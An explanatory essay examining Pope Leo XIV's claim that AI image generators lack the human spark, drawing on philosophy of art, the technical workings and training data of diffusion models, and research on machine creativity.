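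Jorge Luis Borges had tried a similar experiment with words in his story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939). A French writer of the early twentieth century sets out to compose some chapters of *Don Quixote* without copying them, and produces text that matches Cervantes word for word. Both versions call history the mother of truth. The narrator says this is conventional praise in Cervantes, but that Menard, a contemporary of the pragmatist philosopher William James, is making the startling claim that history creates truth instead of recording it. The empty windows in the two pictures differ similarly. In the survivor's picture they may mean that her neighbors were dead, while in the other they may be empty only because windows in such pictures usually are.

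Borges was at least partly joking, and not everyone accepts the moral. Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin argued in the 1980s that Menard had merely produced another copy of *Don Quixote*, since the same text is the same work whoever writes it down. But in *Languages of Art* (1968), Goodman had separated arts like literature, where a correct copy is as genuine as the manuscript, from arts like painting, where even the most exact copy is not the original. So someone who agrees with them about Menard may still accept that the two pictures are different works. Goodman's distinction doesn't address whether both are works of *art*.

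### Forgery and performance

Forgery is the most familiar case in which origin matters, and Denis Dutton gave an influential explanation of why in "Artistic Crimes" (1979). He describes a man who hears a recording of a very fast piano piece by Liszt and admires the player's control. A friend then tells him that the pianist recorded it at practice speed and the engineers sped up the tape. The man loses his enthusiasm, and Dutton thinks he should. He argued that every work of art is in some sense a performance, the result of a human activity in which someone solved problems and overcame obstacles. People who admire the work are admiring an achievement, and a forgery misleads them about what it was.

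A viewer who believes survivors painted both pictures may admire the restrained gray of the sky, given what the painter had seen. If the viewer then learns that a generator made one of them, the viewer can no longer credit a painter with restraint in that picture. The generator's engineers achieved something different, and admiring it is more like admiring a well-designed car.

Alfred Lessing had argued in 1965 that the fault in a forgery is not aesthetic. His example was *The Supper at Emmaus*, which Han van Meegeren painted in the 1930s and sold as a Vermeer. Experts had called it a masterpiece, and it looked just as good after it was exposed as a forgery. It lacked Vermeer's originality, which is a matter of history. Leo can accept this more easily than Dutton could, because Leo placed the ontological difference before the aesthetic one and does not need the pictures to differ in beauty.

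Forgery is still an imperfect comparison. Van Meegeren was a person, and his paintings would presumably be art of some sort if he had signed them with his own name. The false signature was what made them wrong. If the gallery labels the generated picture honestly, nobody is misled about any achievement, and the argument against forgery doesn't apply.

Two later philosophers took the idea of performance literally. In *An Ontology of Art* (1989), Gregory Currie proposed that a painting, as a work of art, is a type of action rather than a canvas. The action is arriving at a particular arrangement of colors by a particular route, and anyone who did the same would have performed the same work. David Davies modified this in *Art as Performance* (2004). In his view, the work is the one actual performance by which an artist gave people something to appreciate, and the canvas is what they use to appreciate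 it.

If either Currie or Davies is right, Leo's unstated premise is true, since a work *is* how it came to be, and only the survivor's canvas is the result of a performance. Their view also best justifies the word "ontological". But it has consequences that are hard to accept. On Davies's theory, strictly speaking, no painting has ever hung on a wall, and museum visitors see only what the works left behind. Davies thinks this is acceptable because the theory fits the way critics judge art, by asking what the artist did, but many other philosophers disagree. A generator also reaches its picture through a long series of steps. To exclude it, Currie and Davies have to say that the steps must be things somebody did for reasons, which is Kant's condition again.

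### A third painter

The example has so far favored Leo's view more than it should, because the survivor differs from the generator both in being a person and in having been there. Her picture is testimony, and it would lose some of its power if she turned out to have invented the street. That has little to do with art, since a diary or a statement in court is also testimony.

Imagine a third identical picture, made by a commercial illustrator who has never been near a war. He worked from photographs, to a deadline, for a magazine he doesn't read. Like Picasso, who was not in Guernica when it was bombed, he didn't witness what he depicted. Leo has to draw the line between the illustrator and the generator, not between the survivor and the generator, unless he wants to say that the illustrator didn't make art.

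The comparison loses much of its emotional force here, because both the illustrator and the machine worked from other people's pictures of a disaster that neither had experienced. Some real differences of origin remain. The illustrator had a picture in mind that the canvas could fail to match, which matters to Aquinas; he had reasons for the empty windows, if only that figures take longer, which matters to Kant; and he did something that a colleague might admire, which matters to Dutton. These differences are much more modest than the phrase "spark of humanity" suggests.

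### Formalism

Formalists hold that what matters in a work of art is its arrangement of lines, colors, sounds or words, not its history. Clive Bell, an English critic, gave the best-known version in his book *Art* (1914). He thought all visual art has "significant form", meaning combinations of lines and colors that arouse a special aesthetic emotion. A viewer needs no knowledge of life to appreciate it, and it doesn't matter whether the forms came from Paris last week or from Babylon thousands of years ago. Bell would not have cared that the town in the pictures was bombed or who remembered it. Since the three pictures have the same form, either all of them are art or none is.

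Bell granted that an exact copy of a painting would move people as much as the original. But he doubted that anyone could make one, because a copyist does not share the state of mind that guided the artist's hand, so small differences creep in. This suggests that Bell thought form carried something of the maker after all, but also that he would have to accept a machine whose output had the right form.

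Danto's red canvases are one reply, although Bell could insist that either all of them are art or none are. Kendall Walton offered a subtler reply in "Categories of Art" (1970), again using *Guernica*. He imagined a society that has no painting but has an art form called guernicas, reliefs that share the colors and shapes of Picasso's picture but bulge and jut out in different ways. Picasso's flat version would look cold or lifeless to those people, though it looks violent to everyone else. How a work looks therefore depends on the category people see it in, and Walton argued that the correct category depends partly on the work's history. So even a formalist who judges by appearance alone can't ignore origin completely.

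This weakens formalism but doesn't establish the difference Leo claims. If Walton is right, viewers should see the generated picture as a generated picture, and its qualities will be those that stand out when it is compared with others of that kind. It might be unusually quiet for a generated picture, for example, and it could still be art.

Critics of Leo could also appeal to "The Intentional Fallacy", a 1946 essay by W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley. They argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. They still accepted that a designing mind causes a poem, though readers often take the essay to mean that makers are irrelevant. They wrote that a poem does not come about by accident and that its words come "out of a head, not out of a hat". They denied only that the mind's design is the standard for judging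 the poem, whereas Leo's claim is about the cause.

In *The Possibility of Criticism* (1970), Beardsley argued that a text can mean something no author meant, citing misprints and computer-generated verse. The generated picture could have meaning in the same way, and critics could interpret the empty windows without asking anybody. Yet when Beardsley came to define art in the early 1980s, he required that someone make the work intending it to be able to satisfy an aesthetic interest. He judged a work's merit by what is there to see and its status as art partly by where it came from. These positions are consistent, and Leo's word "before" allows roughly the same combination.

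The generated picture is a borderline case under Beardsley's definition. The person who prompted it may have wanted something good to look at, which is the kind of intention the definition requires, but contributed so little that it is hard to say they produced the picture.

### If a museum says it is art

According to institutional theories, what makes something art lies outside the work. George Dickie proposed in 1974 that a work of art is an artifact on which someone acting for the art world has conferred the status of a candidate for appreciation. This explains how a urinal could become Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* in 1917 while the other urinals in the shop did not become art. It also seems to defeat Leo's argument, because if a museum accepts the generated picture and hangs it next to the survivor's, the picture is art regardless of how it was made or whether a pope or philosopher objects.

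Dickie had asked whether paintings by Betsy, a chimpanzee at the Baltimore Zoo, were art. He answered that they would not be art in a natural history museum but could be in an art museum. He added that they would then be the art of the person who exhibited them, because Betsy could not see herself as taking part in an art world. If a curator can turn a chimpanzee's painting into art, the same should go for machine output, but this still depends on a human act, the curator's. Dickie went further in this direction in *The Art Circle* (1984), where he defined an artist as someone who takes part "with understanding" in making a work. A system that understands nothing could not be an artist by that definition, although its output could still be somebody's art.

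In 1980, Richard Wollheim raised a well-known objection to this approach. If the people who confer the status have good reasons for choosing one object over another, those reasons explain what art is, and the ceremony adds nothing. If they don't, it is hard to see why anyone should care what they choose. Someone on Leo's side could raise the same objection with the museum. The museum might answer that it hung the generated picture because it looks extraordinary, but then its case would rest on formalism. Or it might say that the curator wanted to show how easily people can now fake the look of suffering, but then its case would rest on something a person did and meant.

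Dickie could fairly reply that institutions often have reasons that don't amount to a definition. A government may issue a banknote for all sorts of reasons, but the note is money because the government issued it. The counterfeit banknote, which seemed a good comparison for Leo, therefore suits Dickie at least as well, because the origin that matters for a banknote is an official decision rather than a human touch.

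### What the argument proves, and what it still needs

If Leo's description of the machine is accurate, the four steps prove a difference of origin, as even Bell would grant. With the philosophers' help, they prove somewhat more, because some facts about the survivor's picture depend on its origin and do not carry over to its twin. Her picture can contain a mistake, is about a certain street, and is something she accomplished. So the premise that what a work is depends on how it came to be is true of much of what people say about works.

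Some things depend on their origin in this way, but it doesn't follow that art is one of them. Leo needs the further premise that something must come from a person's act to be art at all. Without it, a critic can accept every difference so far and still call the generated picture art with an unusual history, just as a laboratory diamond is still a diamond.

Leo could make the premise true by definition, as Maritain more or less does. But then someone who uses "art" more broadly is only using the word differently, not overlooking a fact about the world. Morris Weitz argued in 1956 that no definition could settle such matters, because art is an open concept that people extend, or decline to extend, as new cases arrive. He noted that people sometimes call a piece of driftwood a sculpture. On his view, people decide whether machine output is art rather than discover it. *Jacques Maritain's Definition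 of Art*, an article that defends Maritain against this kind of argument, emphasizes that his definition can accommodate conceptual art, where the idea may matter more than any object. That is a real merit in a definition from 1920, but it does not show that the definition is right about machine output.

A more promising way to support the premise is to explain why people have art. If they go to it mainly to find out what another person saw, meant and managed to do, then a picture that nobody meant lacks the main thing and can reasonably be put in another category. Dutton and Davies give real support to this view, which requires no belief in God. But it is a view about what is worth caring about in art, so someone who goes to pictures for color and composition can reject it without getting any fact wrong.

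Leo's own reason is probably theological. He reminded the museum directors that human beings are made in God's image. If they are, a person's act is a special origin, and we would expect it to mark a difference in kind. A Catholic who accepts this has the missing premise, or something close to it. Leo did not argue for that premise in either speech, and he could not have assumed that all the artists and museum directors he addressed shared it, since their beliefs varied.

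## Do image generators only calculate from other people's pictures?

Leo XIV told the artists that a machine generates "through statistical calculation based on millions of images created by others", a claim that engineers can check. The output of image generators does depend on calculation from existing pictures, though the machine doesn't store pictures and paste parts of them together on request, as some listeners may have imagined. For some small systems, researchers can now write the calculation down.

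### From noise to a picture

Most of the generators whose designs are public are diffusion models. To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers giving the color of each dot, or pixel. A program trains a diffusion model by repeating three steps an enormous number of times:

1. It takes a training picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε, using the formula x_t = √ᾱ·x₀ + √(1−ᾱ)·ε. The number ᾱ sets how much of the picture survives. At ᾱ = 1 the picture is intact, and at ᾱ = 0 only noise remains.
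2. It feeds the noisy picture and the noise level into a neural network, which is a very large adjustable formula. The network's output is an estimate of the noise.
3. It compares the estimate with the noise it really added, and adjusts the network slightly to make the squared error smaller.

The program can subtract the network's estimate of the noise from a noisy picture to get an estimate of the clean one. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels. The network makes its first estimate even though there is no picture under the noise.

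A written prompt steers the process because the network also takes text as input. During training it receives each picture's caption in numerical form, so its estimates come to depend on whether the caption mentions, say, a bombed town. Many systems then exaggerate the prompt's effect. They compute one estimate with the text and one without it, multiply the difference by a number w greater than 1, and add the result to the estimate without the text: ε̂ = ε_without + w·(ε_with − ε_without). Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced this technique in 2022. It makes pictures fit the prompt better but vary less, so these systems depart by design from the statistics of their training pictures.

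The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a current system of this kind. A language model that can also process pictures turns the prompt into numbers. Another component compresses pictures by a factor of 16 in each direction, so a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. The denoising network works on that grid. *Wan-Image* (2026), from another Alibaba team, also uses a language model as a "Planner" to interpret the request before a diffusion network produces the pixels. Language models learn largely from text, so "based on images" only partly describes these systems.

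Other generators build a picture from tokens, which are codes for small pieces of it. The model predicts each token from those before it, much as a chatbot predicts words. OpenAI said in 2025 that the image generator in GPT-4o worked this way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the company declined to specify whether its later Images 2.0 uses diffusion, token-by-token prediction or a hybrid. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes a model from the chip company NVIDIA that falls between diffusion and token-by-token prediction. It uses tokens, but it starts with all of them hidden and fills in many at a time.

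Leo's phrase "statistical calculation" applies to all of these designs, since training adjusts a formula until it fits a large collection of examples. But the phrase doesn't describe what such a calculation can produce, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Two one-pixel pictures

Suppose the whole training set is two one-pixel pictures, a black one with the value −1 and a white one with the value +1. The program picks one, sets ᾱ to 0.5 and adds noise. The result is 0.2. What is the best estimate of the original?

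With ᾱ = 0.5, the formula shrinks the two pictures to about −0.71 and +0.71 before it adds the noise. The value 0.2 is closer to +0.71, so the original was probably white, but more noise could also have moved the black pixel there. Based on the bell curve for the noise, the chances are about 64% for white and 36% for black. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two pictures weighted by those chances, which is 0.64 × (+1) + 0.36 × (−1) = 0.28. For this training set, the general formula is tanh(√ᾱ·x/(1−ᾱ)), which here is tanh(0.283) ≈ 0.28.

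At this point, the ideal denoiser has blended the two pictures into a gray that appears in neither. Suppose the program now lowers the noise level to ᾱ = 0.9, using its current estimates of the picture and the noise. The pixel moves only to about 0.26, but with so little noise left, a black pixel is very unlikely to have ended up there. The chance of white rises above 99%, and the estimate jumps to 0.99. Further rounds bring it to +1. If the process starts on the other side of zero, it ends at −1. A start at exactly zero would stay there, but the chance of that is nil. So when the process finishes, the ideal denoiser can only return one of its two training pictures.

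*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a diffusion model that exactly fit any finite set of training pictures could only reproduce those pictures. As the unfinished picture gets closer to one training picture, that picture becomes more probable as its origin, and the next step pulls more strongly toward it. A token-by-token generator that matched its training set exactly would have the same problem, because it would give every other picture a probability of zero.

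A diffusion model that perfectly achieved its training objective would therefore only copy its training images. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a model's output must come from its failure to achieve that objective. This challenges both the view that generators are original because they have learned so well and the view that a statistical method can only produce an average.

### Where the new pictures come from

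Kamb and Ganguli, who work in applied physics at Stanford University, looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. They studied convolutional networks, an older and simpler type with two built-in limits. Such a network computes its estimate for each pixel from only a small neighborhood around it. It also applies the same rule everywhere, so it has no information about a pixel's position except from clues at the edges of the picture.

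With these limits, the best possible denoiser pulls each neighborhood toward a small patch of some training picture, rather than pulling the whole picture toward one training picture. Neighborhoods that are far apart can be pulled toward different training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. In their simplest example, the training set has one all-black and one all-white picture, and neighborhoods are three pixels wide. An unlimited denoiser would return one of the two pictures. The limited one can return a vast number of black-and-white patterns that nobody drew, using only pixel values from the training set. In these patterns, each pixel has the majority color of the three-by-three block around it.

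The theory's formula can produce a picture without a trained network, using only the training pictures, some starting noise and the size of the neighborhood at each stage. Kamb and Ganguli measured the neighborhood sizes in real networks. They then gave the same noise to the formula and to trained networks, and compared the results on four collections of very small pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and animals, and celebrity faces. For the best-matching network on each collection, the median r² was between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

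The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in the process, the neighborhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere. On faces, one kind of network matched a version of the theory in which patches stay where they were in the training pictures. That makes sense, because the eyes and mouths were in nearly the same place in all the training faces.

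For these small systems Leo's description is almost literally true. It is less certain for current generators, which use attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their formula on 100 pictures from a network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula for pure copying. The network often seemed to have carved a coherent object out of the mosaic, and they leave explaining this fully to later work. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on the mosaic theory, still calls the theory "a potential mechanism".

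Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They found that originality depends on when training stops. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 grayscale images of celebrity faces, each 32 pixels wide, and had the networks generate 10,000 faces at various points in training. They counted a generated face as memorized if its nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

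The networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures they had learned from. Memorization began later, after roughly 300 steps for every picture in the training set, so a network trained on 1,000 faces would start to copy after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 32,768 faces after nearly 10 million. A developer who stops training after the faces become good but before copying begins gets new faces of good quality. With fewer than about 330 training faces, copying would start before the pictures were any good.

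Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger collections delay copying even when the network sees every picture at every training step, so the delay is not just a result of seeing each picture less often. They attribute it to networks learning smooth, general patterns first and the fine detail of particular training pictures much later. Their networks had at most 16 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than commercial generators have, and larger networks reached both stages sooner. They also used a simpler training method than most developers do, although the two stages appeared with the usual method in a test on artificial data.

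The explanations are compatible, since a network's design and its training time can both prevent copying, but they suggest different relationships between a new picture and the training pictures. In a mosaic, each small patch comes from some training picture. On Bonnaire and colleagues' account, a network whose training stops in time has learned something that hardly depends on which pictures it was trained on. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training two networks on separate sets of faces that had no pictures in common. Once each set reached about 100,000 faces, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same new face, much as two good opinion polls of different people give about the same result. "Statistical" accurately describes such a picture, but the picture depends very little on any one of the "others" whose images Leo mentioned.

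### When generators do copy

Real generators sometimes copy their training pictures. The best-known early evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who in 2023 tried to recover training pictures from Stable Diffusion, a generator whose training set was public. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in that set and generated 500 pictures for each. The 175 million results included near-exact copies of about a hundred training pictures. That is very few, especially since they had chosen the pictures most likely to be copied, but it shows that generators can store some of the pictures they learned from.

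In January 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen showed that finding examples of copying didn't require a long search. They got the image generator Midjourney to produce close imitations of stills from well-known films, sometimes with prompts that named neither the film nor the character. The explanation is probably the same as for Stable Diffusion. A famous still appears on thousands of websites, so the network has far more opportunity to learn its particular details.

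*Imagen 3* (2024), a report on a Google generator, describes removing duplicates from the training data and giving less weight to similar pictures, so that the output would not follow particular training pictures too closely. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* also lists a filter for duplicates. These measures should make exact copies rarer, but outsiders can't measure how much rarer without searching the training set, which companies seldom publish.

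### How many pictures, and whose

"Millions" is accurate for some generators and far too low for others. NVIDIA's team trained *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* on 137 million captioned pictures, mostly from two public collections of web images. *Lens* (2026) reports about 800 million. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video generator that also learned from still pictures, and its developers selected 5 billion of these from more than 10 billion. However, models don't always learn from every picture collected. The *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) team also started with more than 10 billion pictures and kept about 4.5 billion, but used only around 250 million of those in the main training run.

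Most of these pictures aren't art in any ordinary sense. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists portraits, landscapes, objects, slides and posters, along with "artistic content". People didn't make all of the pictures, either. For *Lens*, a program placed text on random backgrounds, varying the font, blur and angle, to teach the model to render writing. The same training set includes public collections of synthetic pictures, and Qwen's developers add synthetic pictures once the training resolution reaches 512 pixels. AI models also write many of the captions. The NVIDIA team used a model to redescribe the web pictures but kept some of the original captions, because people like to put words such as "high quality" and "4k" in their prompts, and model-written captions don't normally include them.

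Several developers, however, try to keep AI-generated pictures out of their training data. The *Imagen 3* team removed them so that the model would not pick up their typical flaws. *Wan-Image* describes a classifier that scores how likely each picture is to be authentic, and the *Symbiotic-MoE* team also blocks websites that contain many generated pictures. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) allows some synthetic pictures in the later stages of training but keeps the share of real ones above 70%. This suggests that generators still depend heavily on pictures that AI did not make, which supports Leo. But the developers' reasons are technical. They want realistic detail and variety, and a photograph from an automatic camera would serve them as well as one by an artist.

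Some companies use licensed pictures. Adobe, for example, says it trained the first version of its Firefly generator on pictures from its own stock library and on works whose copyright had expired. Licensing changes the legal and moral position of the people who made the pictures, but the generator still calculates from images "created by others".

Leo's phrase fits the last stage of training least well. By then the generator can already make pictures, and the developers adjust it according to how good they are. For Qwen-Image-2.0, they use human feedback to train separate models that score beauty, portrait quality and fidelity to the prompt, then adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes this kind of training on two other generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. A scoring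 model was trained on votes between pairs of pictures made for the same prompt. Each generator was then trained for 150 rounds on 1,152 of its own pictures per round, or about 173,000 in all.

In these rounds the generator learns from its own output. *PromptEcho* (2026) describes a version that needs no original pictures or human votes at this stage, because another AI model scores how well each generated picture matches its caption. So current generators don't calculate only from other people's pictures. Some also use people's opinions of the generators' own pictures, which is still a human contribution, but more like the influence of buyers than that of a teacher.

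### Artists learn from other artists too

The usual objection to Leo's phrase is that it describes human artists just as well. Joshua Reynolds, the first president of the Royal Academy in London, told his students in 1769 that invention is "little more than a new combination" of images already gathered in the memory, and that nothing can come of nothing. His account is close to the patch mosaic. Vincent van Gogh painted some twenty copies after Jean-François Millet, and John Paul II's craftsman also works from what already exists. By this argument, if learning from others' pictures disqualifies a machine, it should also disqualify most of the painters in the Louvre.

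The best reply is that painters also learn from their own experience. Van Gogh worked from black-and-white prints of Millet and chose the colors himself, comparing this to a musician interpreting a composer. He had also seen fields at noon himself and knew what it was to be tired. An image generator has never felt rain, even if it has processed a million pictures of it. This fits Leo's encyclical, which ties the spark of humanity to experience.

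The reply is weaker if it means only that generators learn only from art. Most of the training pictures are photographs, which carry a great deal of information about the world. To test how much art a generator needs, Hui Ren and colleagues trained one in a 2024 study on a collection from which they had removed paintings, drawings and other graphic art, then showed it a few examples of one artist's style. People judged its imitations to be about as good as those of generators trained on huge amounts of art. So a generator, like a student, can learn what things look like mostly from sources other than art, and needs only a little art to pick up a style. But it still learned everything from pictures, and photographs of rain didn't give it anything like the experience of standing in it.

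Another reply is about consent. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) mentions friends of the reporter who now compete with systems built partly on "uncompensated creative labor". An illustrator who puts work online expects other illustrators to look at it and perhaps learn from it, but may never have agreed to its use in a commercial product. This is a serious complaint about how companies obtained the pictures, but it doesn't help with Leo's ontological claim, because a generator trained entirely with permission would produce the same kind of thing.

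Critics also point to scale. Someone who looked at a new picture every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day would need about 380 years to get through the 800 million used for *Lens*. A student who learns to paint like Rubens becomes one more painter, while people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). These numbers are a good reason to treat the two kinds of learning differently in law or commerce. They don't show a difference in kind, since a painter who lived for 380 years and looked at pictures all day would still be a painter, but they do suggest that people learn differently. A child who has spent years looking at and handling other things can draw a recognizable cat after seeing a few cats and even fewer drawings of them.

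People and image generators also differ in how their new work departs from old. According to Kamb and Ganguli, a generator is original because it falls short of its objective. People sometimes produce something new that way too. In 1515 Albrecht Dürer made a woodcut of a rhinoceros he had never seen, working from a written description and a sketch, and gave it plates like armor and an extra little horn on its back. The print is inaccurate but has been famous for five centuries. But Dürer was trying to show an animal, and he could have corrected the horn if someone had told him it was wrong. A diffusion model's training objective concerns noise rather than animals. People can also depart from their source on purpose, as Van Gogh did with his colors, and explain why.

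The objection therefore succeeds against the phrase "based on images created by others", which also describes the work of nearly every artist. But it doesn't refute Leo's whole position, because he also tied the difference to the missing spark.

### What the description can settle

Leo's sentence is a good short description for a general audience. Generators work by statistical calculation and depend on images that came mostly from people. The sentence understates how many pictures the largest systems use, and it leaves out text, synthetic pictures and feedback. It would be wrong only if it meant that generators paste together stored pictures or can't produce anything new, and Leo didn't make either claim.

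The accuracy of the claim about other people's pictures doesn't settle whether machine output is art. If a company trained a generator only on footage from unattended security cameras, and then improved it with automatic scores, no person would have composed any of its training pictures. Leo would presumably still see an ontological difference between its output and art, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the claim.

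Calculation doesn't exclude art, either. The American artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings, which other people carry out and museums collect. An artist could in principle take Kamb and Ganguli's formula and two small pictures, work out a black-and-white pattern by hand, and paint it on a wall. That would be statistical calculation based on existing images, but few critics would deny that it could be art, because someone chose to do it for a reason. So knowing how noise turns into a picture doesn't establish that art must come from a person's act, which is the premise Leo still needs.

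## Could a machine ever gain what the Pope says it lacks?

When Leo XIV told the artists that algorithms lack the spark, he used the present tense and didn't say whether the lack is permanent. His encyclical can be read either way. In paragraph 99 he flatly denies that AI systems have experiences, a body or a conscience, but in paragraph 98 he warns that statements about AI soon go out of date and that even the people who design these systems understand little about how they work.

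The remark about designers is more awkward for Leo, because someone who doesn't know how a system works can't easily be sure what it lacks. He could fairly answer that nobody needs to trace every number in a network to know that it has no body. That answer is less convincing for experience, because nobody knows how to tell from a system's design whether it has any. In paragraph 233, he also denies a moral conscience to every computational system, which extends his claim from existing systems to any that people could build.

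The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two departments issued under Pope Francis, is similarly ambiguous. It says AI cannot "currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves open the possibility that later systems could. One paragraph earlier, it attributes "inherent limitations" to AI's "logical-mathematical framework", and these would also apply to any later system that was still a computer.

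The note mainly argues that "intelligence" means different things for machines and humans. Engineers call a system intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it arrives at them. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. People learn from an illness, a reconciliation or "even a simple sunset", and the Vatican holds that no device "working solely with data" can match this. Whether a future machine could match it depends on which part of human intelligence the "spark" refers to.

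### Novelty

If the spark is the ability to come up with something new, machines may already have it. In an essay for the online magazine IAI, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden describes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone first compared the heart to a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style, such as another Impressionist painting. Transformational creativity changes a rule of the style, which makes possible things that were impossible before. Classical portraits kept to a single viewpoint, so a face in profile showed only one eye. Cubism dropped that rule, and in *The Weeping Woman* (1937) Picasso put both eyes on the same side of the face.

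Boden thought that computers had modeled all three kinds of creativity, though she didn't conclude that they were "really" creative. A program can transform its own rules by changing them at random, so she thought the main obstacle was judging value. A computer can combine words at random forever, but somebody has to decide which combinations are worth keeping, and she didn't expect a program to do that any time soon.

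A program by the computer scientist Karl Sims shows what she meant. In 1994 he let virtual creatures evolve and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the winners instead grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, a new and surprising solution that didn't involve walking.

Value is easier to define in a game. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from 28.4 million moves by professional players and then from about 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. Every game ended in a win or a loss, so the program always had a clear result to learn from. Lee said afterward that its play had shown him how uncreative much human play was. Pictures have no final score, but developers train scoring models on people's votes. These models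 partly supply what Boden thought was missing, although the taste still comes from the voters.

Recent comparisons of people and machines give mixed results:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) | Pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants | No significant difference between AI and people in creative performance (−0.05 standard deviations) |
| Rondini and colleagues (2025) | 255 people rated pictures by artists, by non-artists and by an image generator | Artists came first, then non-artists, then the generator with much human guidance, then the generator with little |
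| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) | Models and 100,000 people listed words as unrelated in meaning as possible | GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people beat every model on average |

The study of pictures is the most relevant to Leo's speech and the most favorable to him. However, it tested only one kind of generator, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are about particular models rather than machines in general. Listing unrelated words is also a very different task from painting.

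So if Leo meant that machines can't produce anything new, he made an empirical claim that is already in doubt and could prove completely false. Ada Lovelace made a similar claim in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". But before Leo became pope, the Vatican had already given up most of this claim in *Antiqua et Nova*, which accepts that AI can suggest "novel solutions" its programmers did not anticipate.

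### Agency

Many philosophers think that novelty and value aren't enough to make something creative. Suppose you find a beautiful arrangement of stones on a beach and call it creative. Then someone convinces you that waves arranged the stones. You would probably stop calling the arrangement creative, even though it is just as beautiful. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes, who use this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conclude that "creative" implies something about how a thing came about, even when people apply the word only to the thing.

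In their view, calling something creative implies that an agent was responsible for it, because "creative" is a term of praise and people don't praise what nobody did. In an article for the Institute of Art and Ideas (2021), they argue that this is why people hesitate to call an image generator creative even when they admire its pictures. They don't rule out that a program could be an agent, but say it is "not at all clear" that present ones are. In the encyclopedia, they call agency a possible "final frontier" for artificial creativity.

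Brainard adds in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that creativity needs curiosity, a motivation to find things out, and that current AI has none. Leo XIV similarly described art as a search that "never ceases to dig deeper". AlphaGo searched enormous numbers of positions, but it would be odd to say it was curious about any of them.

The most thorough reply is *Creativity Reconsidered* by Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026). They accept that a person who knocks paint onto a canvas and accidentally produces a lovely picture has not been creative, but they deny that this is because the person had no conscious intention. Artists often work without a clear idea of what they are making and can't explain afterward how they did it. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonize, which is no accident even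 though the guitar intends nothing. On their view, training tunes a neural network in much the same way that a songwriter's life tunes the songwriter.

A guitar that plays one chord is not creative, however, so Pearson and colleagues also require the system to be organized in a way that lets it produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. Intentions matter as evidence of this. If a painter says what she is going to paint and then paints it, we can be fairly sure it wasn't a fluke. But if a black box kept producing masterpieces, its consistency would be enough evidence.

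This deals well with the spilled paint but less well with praise. People praise a reliable machine the way they praise a good car, but Paul and Stokes mean the kind of praise that goes with responsibility. Pearson and colleagues also appeal to usage, showing that "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news. They admit that some of those uses may come from people denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, as "medical AI" means AI for medicine.

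Leo could still accept their whole account, because it is about creativity and his claim is about art. He could say that a black box is creative in their sense but lacks the spark, because what it makes doesn't come from a person.

In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) addresses Leo's subject more directly, describing art as the result of "making a lot of choices". A writer makes roughly ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative.

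*Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (Wong, 2024) replies that artists have often given up choices on purpose. Dadaists dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they fell. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Critics once mocked the Impressionists because their pictures seemed to take less work than academic ones. Wong concludes that the number of decisions can't be what makes something art, and these cases support him. But he agrees that the programs lack thought and intention, and he doesn't regard them as artists. His examples defend people who use chance or machines, so they do little to show that a machine could be an artist.

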